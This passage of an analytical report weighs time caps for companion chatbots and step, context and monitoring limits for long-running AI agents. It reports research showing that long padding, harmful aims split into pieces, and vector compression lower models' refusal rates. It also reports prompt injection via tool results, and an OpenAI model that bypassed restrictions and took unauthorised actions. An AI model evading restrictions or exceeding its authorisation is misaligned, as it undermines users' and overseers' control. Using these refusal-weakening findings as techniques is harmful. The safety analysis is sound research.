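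In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a winning bidder for the platform and said that no under-18 accounts would transfer. Accounts belonging to minors it has mistaken for adults could still transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### Whether the cap or the ban helped

Character.AI does not appear to have published any measurement of how the cap or the ban affected teenagers' distress, their total chatbot use or their movement to other services. Its figures on average use are of limited help. Blake and colleagues cite a company disclosure that its younger users averaged 75 minutes a day. In October 2026, its new chief executive told the bankruptcy court that active users averaged about 120 minutes. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that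 it is unclear from the filing whether the company measured this before or after the ban. The two averages also cover different groups, so the higher figure does not show that use rose.

The 75-minute figure suggests that the original two-hour cap affected heavier users, since someone who spends 75 minutes on the platform every day never reaches it. Blake and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of 14-year-olds using Character.AI for more than seven hours in a day. A two-hour cap would cut seven hours of daily use by 71%, provided the user did not open a second account or another app.

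| Invented pattern of use | Weekly total without a cap | Weekly total with a two-hour daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes every day | 8.75 hours | 8.75 hours |
| 30 minutes on weekdays, 4 hours on each weekend day | 10.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 7 hours every day | 49 hours | 14 hours |

The cap therefore mainly affects heavy use, as a time cap should. But it also restricts someone who writes fiction all weekend and barely uses the platform on school days, and allows that person less time than someone who uses it daily.

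Anand said that the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base after it introduced measures such as filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and notifications about time spent. He expected the ban to drive away more users, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. The notifications may have contributed little to the earlier losses, since the other measures changed what the characters would do. The company's user count doesn't show whether the teenagers who left stopped using chatbots, moved to a competitor or registered again as adults.

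The bankruptcy does not show what the ban cost the company either. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings attribute the failure partly to legal costs but describe the business as unsustainable even without them. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month of advertising, to about $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. The ban evidently did not stop revenue from growing, though revenue might have grown faster without it.

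Researchers could estimate the ban's effect by comparing people who turned 18 shortly before 25 November 2025 with people who turned 18 a few months later. The two groups would be nearly the same age, but only the younger group would have lost access. Researchers could measure each group's use of the platform from Character.AI's records, but they would need surveys to measure sleep, distress and use of other chatbots. Errors in the age checks would make the comparison less precise, since some of the younger group kept access.

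### What teenagers have written about restrictions

Two studies from September 2026 analyse teenagers' Reddit posts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities related to chatbots. They searched for terms associated with attachment, distress and overuse, then had a language model judge whether a teenager had probably written each post. Software grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by topic, and the researchers interpreted the groups.

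Some of the users accepted that minors need protection. One suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, but objected to restrictions that treated sexual content as the only use of these apps. Another wrote that the app had helped their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor.

A similar reaction can follow any sudden loss of access. One user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban but criticised the company for not addressing the psychological impact of "suddenly disabling access" for young people who had become dependent on it. Such distress is a reason to offer other support and to withdraw access gradually, perhaps with a cap that shrinks over several weeks. It is a weaker reason to leave access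 unchanged, since panic at an outage is also a sign of dependence.

In other posts, users described how they responded to losing access. Some copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. One built a replacement platform with an AI coding tool. Another thought they could recreate a character elsewhere but that it would not feel like the same companion. Attachment to a particular character may therefore make switching less attractive, even though it is technically easy.

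In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) sampled general communities for teenagers and parents, which also attract casual users and sceptics. They collected posts from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 and kept 1,628 about young people's use of AI companions: 1,489 from teenagers' communities and 139 from parents'. Three researchers read posts to develop a set of categories, which a language model then applied to the whole collection.

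| Theme | Teenagers' communities | Parents' communities |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Teenagers raised dependence more than any other risk, which may explain why some of them supported limits. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents notice what is visible from outside the conversation, such as hours of use late at night, or what stands out when they read a chat log. Parents would therefore tend to miss a conversation about a fight with a friend.

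A time cap has the same limitation because it depends only on hours of use. It applies equally to a teenager who is using a character to put off sleep and one who is rehearsing a difficult conversation. Blake and colleagues found emotional, creative and identity-related uses on Character.AI's Discord, and a daily cap does not distinguish among them.

### What forum posts cannot establish

These studies show that some people experienced restrictions as a loss, but they cannot show how common that was. A teenager who lost access and did not mind has little reason to post about it. Namvarpour and colleagues also chose their search terms to find attachment and distress, so the share of distressed posts in their collection cannot be used to estimate the share of distressed users.

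The posts do not establish their writers' ages either. In a test of 1,000 posts, the language model that Namvarpour and colleagues used was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had that label. It relied on clues such as references to teachers, exams and parents, so it would more easily miss older teenagers who had left school.

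Most importantly, the posts do not follow the same people over time. Someone who felt worse in the first week of a ban may have felt better two months later, or may have been getting worse before it began. The studies also cover many platforms and several years, so they do not compare users before and after Character.AI's ban. They are more useful for identifying what a proper study should measure, including whether users lose support and whether they move to other services.

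### Laws that require reminders

Lawmakers in California and New York have chosen reminders instead of time caps for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes customer-service bots and some others. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human, but the user can carry on immediately.

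New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of any age. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not be given more than once a day. The law does not require the notices to suggest a break, so any interruption is incidental to reminding users what the chatbot is.

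China's measures on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft proposed that providers use pop-ups or similar notices to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also proposed a mode for minors that would let guardians limit the time spent. These were draft proposals, and the final measures determine what providers must now do.

| Rule | Who it covers | Interval or limit | Must use stop? |
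|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's cap, from 29 October 2025 | Users it judges to be under 18 | Two hours a day at first | Yes, for the rest of the day |
| Character.AI's ban, from 25 November 2025 | Users it judges to be under 18 | No open-ended chat | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | Reminder every three hours | No |
| New York's AI companion law | All users | Notice at the start and every three hours | No |
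| China's December 2025 draft | All users | Reminder after two hours | No |
| The same draft's controls for minors | Minors whose guardians set a limit | Chosen by the guardian | At the guardian's limit |

California's three-hour interval between break reminders is long for the people these laws are meant to protect. A teenager who uses a companion chatbot for 75 minutes a day, or even two hours, would never see a reminder. Someone who chatted for seven hours without stopping would see two. A short pause could also restart the three-hour count, depending on how a company defines a "continuing" interaction.

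California's rule also applies only to users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that relies on declared ages will miss teenagers who lie about their age. New York avoids this problem by covering everyone, but it also sends adults a notice that many of them will find pointless.

The effect of the reminders is unknown. OpenAI voluntarily introduced similar ones in ChatGPT and has not published evidence that they change behaviour. A companion chatbot may also undermine them. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described a character that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. Preventing characters from pressuring users to stay would probably help more than repeating the reminders.

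In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states, so more rules may follow. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that many of these bills copy ineffective approaches from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers a mix of parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls could limit one child's time without limiting every child's, but they depend on parents knowing about the use, and the posts analysed by Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents often miss emotional use.

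### Evidence from China's limits on video games

China has tried mandatory time caps on a far larger scale in video gaming. In 2019, it limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021, it cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies had to register players under their real names, which is a much stricter age check than guessing age from behaviour.

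Zendle, Flick and colleagues found no credible evidence that China's 2019 cap on playing time reduced heavy play, in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China, before and after the rule. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rule as before it. The researchers had decided in advance that only a twofold change would matter in practice, so they did not treat this as a meaningful increase. Further analyses, including one of the 2021 rule, did not change the conclusion.

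The main weakness is that the data did not identify which players were minors. Suppose minors held 20% of the heavily used accounts, and the rule halved the number of those accounts. The total number of heavily used accounts would fall by 10%, but a 12.5% rise among adults over the same period would offset the drop. The study therefore casts doubt on a large overall effect, but it does not show that the rule failed to affect minors.

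If minors did keep playing as much as before, they might have borrowed an adult's account, or some games might not have enforced the limit. Teenagers can get around chatbot limits in similar ways, by using a parent's ChatGPT account, giving a false age, or moving to an app whose operator ignores the rules. A cap on a single platform is easier to avoid than a national cap on all games, so the Chinese experience is a reason to doubt that Character.AI's limit alone would have reduced total chatbot use by much.

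Gaming is a poor comparison in other respects. Games cause concern largely because hours of play displace sleep and schoolwork. Chatbots can do the same, but they can also give dangerous advice or encourage a delusion within minutes. A strict cap on chatbots also takes away more, because they are useful for homework and give some teenagers support. It could also cut off someone who is in crisis and may need help, which is more serious than interrupting a game.

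### What happens within the permitted hours

A time cap reduces exposure to a chatbot but does not change how the chatbot behaves during the time allowed. If every hour carries the same risk, cutting use from seven hours to two reduces the risk by up to 71%. The cap has no effect on users who were already below the limit.

Many of the reported failures can happen quickly. In one account from the study by Namvarpour and colleagues, a character began flirting and continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested behaved harmfully many times within 20 turns. At two minutes a turn, three conversations of that length would fit into a two-hour allowance. Jain told Bloomberg Government that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", and noted that adults are vulnerable too.

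Attachment can also grow within a short daily time limit, as it did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where daily conversations lasted far less than two hours. A daily cap also does not clear the context of a conversation that the user resumes the next day.

A time cap is best suited to harm caused by the amount of time spent chatting. Several of the Reddit accounts describe giving up sleep, schoolwork or time with other people, and a cap that users could not easily avoid would give some of that time back. Limiting total time may still be the wrong approach, because a teenager loses more sleep to two hours of chat after midnight than to three hours in the afternoon. A night-time cut-off like the one in China's 2019 gaming rule would protect sleep more directly than a daily allowance.

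## Agents that work for hours

Limits on a user's time or messages barely affect agents, because a user may send one message and then leave the agent to work. An agent asked to fix a bug might search the code, open several files, edit one, run the tests and start again when they fail. At each step the model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes into the context before the model chooses again (Rashidi, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, 2026). Hundreds of these steps can follow a single user message and still count as one turn, so Bing Chat's original five-turn cap would have allowed five such runs in a session.

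In a chat, the user and the model write most of the text, but much of an agent's context consists of web pages, log files and code returned by tools. One large file can add more text than an hour of conversation.

A useful limit for agents therefore has to count steps, tokens or running time. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a built-in limit on how many times an agent can repeat its loop. Steps are a loose measure, though, because an agent can write a program that performs a thousand operations and run it in a single step.

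### What a tight cap would cost

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions.

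GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

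If a task takes a person 40 hours and an agent works four times as fast, the agent needs ten hours, and a two-hour limit would stop it a fifth of the way through. Within that limit, the agent could finish only tasks that take a person eight hours or less. At the reported rate of growth, task lengths increase about tenfold in a year, so a limit that seems generous when a company sets it could soon become very restrictive.

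But better models do not always need longer runs. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A one-hour limit would probably have interrupted many of the older model's runs and far fewer of the newer one's. Running time depends on the model's speed as well as the task's difficulty, so it is a poor guide to risk.

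Time horizons also make agents sound more dependable than they are. By definition, a model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI systems have completed week-long programming tasks in a test called MirrorCode, but not the hardest ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own measurements, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Stopping a long run to check it can therefore save work as well as prevent harm.

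Equal steps on METR's scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company therefore cannot assume that each halving of an agent's allowance removes the same amount of ability.

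Running out of steps can also waste everything the agent has done so far, as happened to GPT-5.1 in the experiments by Tack and colleagues.

### Refusals in a long agent context

A context cap would reduce agents' performance less if they could not make good use of very long contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how context length affects both agents' performance and their refusals. The tests used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, and harmless tasks for comparison. The harmful tasks cover eight categories, including fraud and disinformation.

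The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and the name of the first tool to use. This made it more likely that failures came from the length of the context, not the difficulty of the task. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks.

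The table shows what happened as the researchers added more random tokens after the task.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% to 40% or lower | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
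| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate had fallen sharply by 200,000 tokens, but the paper gives two different figures for it. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section describes the rate as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues describe severe degradation at around 100,000 tokens in both Grok and GPT-4.1-nano, which is only 5% and 10% of their respective context windows. Capping the context at that length would have lost little useful work from these two models, because they could do little with a longer one. DeepSeek performed much better, so a sensible cap depends on how well each model uses a long context. GPT-5's harmless tasks stopped at 10,000 tokens because longer tests were expensive.

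A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make the agents more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok refused fewer harmful tasks but could not complete even the harmless ones. The most worrying agent is one that refuses less but remains competent. DeepSeek showed this pattern mildly. As the padding grew to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks.

GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are not clearly a safety improvement either. Its scores on harmless tasks halved as its refusals rose, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A model may decline a task because it can no longer work out what to do.

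Because random tokens contain no concessions or harmful examples for a model to imitate, the experiment shows that length alone can change how often models refuse. Salmani and Lewis could not establish this from their adversarial conversations. But refusals rose in some models and fell in others, so the result does not support a general rule that shorter contexts are safer.

Performance also declined more slowly for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the padding came before the task than when it came after. An agent's run resembles the worse arrangement, since the task comes first and tool results are added after it. Repeating the task near the end of the context might help, though the researchers did not test this.

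GPT-4.1-nano performed best with fiction in its context, followed by task-related text, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. These descriptions are a particular concern for agents, because emails, tickets and project files often contain instructions meant for someone else.

Some refusals came only after the agent had started using its tools. The share of these delayed refusals grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok. An agent that refuses to publish false information may already have collected it, so some harm can occur even when the final refusal rate is high. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent's intermediate actions to catch problems that a check on its final answer would miss.

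The results cover only four models, none from Anthropic, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Random tokens are also unlike the code and tool output that fill a real agent's context. And the researchers reached the models through different services, whose own filters may have caused some of the refusals.

### Harmful aims scattered through a text

An agent may also come across a harmful aim in pieces spread over several documents or tool results. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether 15 models would recognise such an aim. They either stated each of 100 harmful requests in full or divided it into two to four incomplete pieces. They then placed this material in passages from books and asked a neutral question that required the model to combine it.

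An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it scored a 5, meaning it fulfilled the harmful aim. The table gives the average safe-response rate.

| How the text presented the aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces, each depending on the last | 54% | 43% | 41% |
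| Four pieces with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Dividing the aim lowered the safe-response rate far more than lengthening the text did. Averaged over the three divided versions, the rate was 55% with no added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. A context cap would therefore have to be well below 16,000 tokens to make much difference, and even with no added text, 45% of replies would still be unsafe.

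Individual models varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 40% between the shortest and longest texts, whereas GPT-5.2 fell only from 85% to 78%. Qwen3-Next improved from 44% to 60%. A reply that combined the pieces incorrectly would also count as safe, so an improvement could partly reflect such errors.

When Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless aims divided in the same ways, it combined them correctly 95% to 100% of the time, so confusion does not explain the main result. With harmful aims in four pieces and 64,000 tokens of text, its safe-response rate was 40%. The model could usually work out what the pieces meant but often failed to refuse the harmful aim they formed.

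At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's safe-response rate on the divided aims rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. The extra reasoning takes more time and computing power but leaves the context intact.

Safety training had much larger drawbacks. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that other researchers had trained to be safer.

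| Version | Safe replies to divided aims | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 55.0% | 36.4% |

SafePATH made the model far safer, but refusing two in five harmless requests would make an agent nearly useless for many jobs. STAR-1 led the model to refuse harmless requests at almost the same rate, but improved safety less than half as much. Retraining is not always less disruptive than a length limit, and a company needs to test the retrained model on harmless work too. These tests used single prompts, so they do not show how often an agent would act on a harmful aim that it had pieced together during a long run.

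### Compaction and refusals

Agents usually get around the limit of their context window through compaction. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, as its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in one task. With compaction, a context cap limits how much the model reads at once but not how long it keeps working.

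Each compaction can also lose something important. Suppose a run produces five million tokens and the software compacts the context every 200,000 tokens, or 25 times. If each compaction has a 1% chance of dropping a particular instruction, the instruction has a 78% chance of surviving the whole run. A company can avoid this by keeping the system prompt and the user's original instructions outside the compacted text.

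Some experimental systems compress text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of summarizing it. A separate model called an encoder produces the vectors, and the main model reads them in place of the original text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, and found that this compression made four small models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

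| Model | Encoder | Refusals without compression | Refusals with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Compression also reduced refusals on two public sets of harmful requests. On one, HarmBench, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 84.0% to 47.5%.

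Nguyen and Lin attribute the decline to how developers train the encoders. Training rewards an encoder for preserving the information needed to reconstruct a text, but not for preserving whatever makes the main model refuse. In Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2, harmful requests normally pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with refusal. After compression, the same requests produced activations much more like those for requests the model would answer. Adding a correction to the compressed vectors brought refusals back to nearly their original level without retraining the model.

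The researchers made the test deliberately severe by compressing the user's entire request. Such systems normally compress a long document and leave the request as ordinary text, which should give the main model a better chance of recognising harm.

Written summaries may avoid this problem. The model learned to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary words, so it should still refuse one that is stated plainly in a summary.

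The effect of compaction on safety depends largely on what the summary keeps, as with summaries made at a reset. If a harmful aim is scattered across the run, a summary that states it in full could make the model safer, but a bland description could make it less safe. Neither Nguyen and Lin nor Fu and colleagues tested written summaries of agent runs, so both possibilities remain open. A company could test them by comparing an agent's refusals just before and just after compaction.

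### OpenAI's safeguards for long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of these problems in practice. The company had built an internal model to work by itself for very long periods, and this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use within the company, it also took actions that its users had not authorised, so OpenAI paused access to it.

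Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it bypass one. A 30-minute limit might have prevented that incident, but it would also have ruled out the long, difficult work that OpenAI built the model to do.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It trained the new model specifically to remember them, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone considering a length limit, because it suggests that training can reduce a weakness that a limit would only avoid. OpenAI does not give before-and-after figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

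The company also added a monitor that follows the whole run. Its previous controls mostly judged individual actions, so a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The new monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the run and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

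OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

These results are encouraging but hard to generalise. OpenAI does not report what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how often it paused harmless runs. The test also reused situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always behave the same way the second time. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious and evidently interrupted users unnecessarily at times, since OpenAI has been adjusting it to reduce such interruptions.

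Later models may need fewer interruptions. OpenAI built another test, based on a different incident, that measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A 0% rate on one test does not rule out the same behaviour in other situations.

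### Step limits, checkpoints and pauses

A company can stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, require a person to approve its work at set points, or pause it when its behaviour looks suspicious. The table applies each approach to an invented task of 500 steps.

| Control | If the agent behaves well | If the agent starts getting around a restriction at step 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 steps | The task remains unfinished unless the user restarts the agent four times | The agent never reaches that step unless the user restarts it |
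| Human checkpoint every 100 steps | A person has to approve the work four times | A careful reviewer can stop it at step 200 |
| Pause triggered by behaviour | No interruption unless there is a false alarm | The run pauses soon after step 180 if the monitor recognises the problem |

The fixed limit is the only one of the three that works without anyone recognising the problem. It also caps costs and ends runs in which an agent keeps repeating the same failed action. But it can stop the agent partway through an operation, such as moving files between folders. In the next run, the agent then has to work out what happened in the last one.

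A low limit does not prevent harm that happens in the first few steps. In a small test, Rashidi capped a GPT-4o mini agent at 3, 5 or 7 tool-use steps and planted instructions in its first tool result. The agent followed them 60%, 60% and 65% of the time, with no significant difference between the caps, though every task needed only three tools.

Human checkpoints preserve the agent's context and bring in someone who knows the task's purpose. That person can also catch ordinary mistakes, which matters because agents still fail many long tasks. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model wrote in its comments to the user that it was bypassing a control, so a person reading along could have stopped it.

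But a person who spends ten seconds on each step needs about 17 minutes to check 100 steps, and over an hour for the four checkpoints in the example. Reviewers will be tempted to approve the work without reading it, especially if the previous three checks found nothing. An agent that runs overnight may also sit idle until someone approves its work in the morning. It makes more sense to require approval before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, spending money or sending messages to outsiders, whenever they occur in the run.

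Pauses triggered by behaviour should disrupt harmless work the least, but only if false alarms are very rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly pauses an agent at 0.1% of harmless steps. A run of 500 harmless steps then has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% reduces that chance to about 5%. A monitor that seems accurate in short tests could therefore interrupt many long runs, and users who see many false alarms may start dismissing real alarms.

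The monitor also needs its own record of the run, because compaction can remove early steps from the agent's context. Even with a full record, the monitor may miss new kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI warns that models working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. As a backup, a company could set a fixed limit on run length, well above the length of its normal tasks. This limit would rarely stop useful work but would still end a run whose misbehaviour the monitor had missed.
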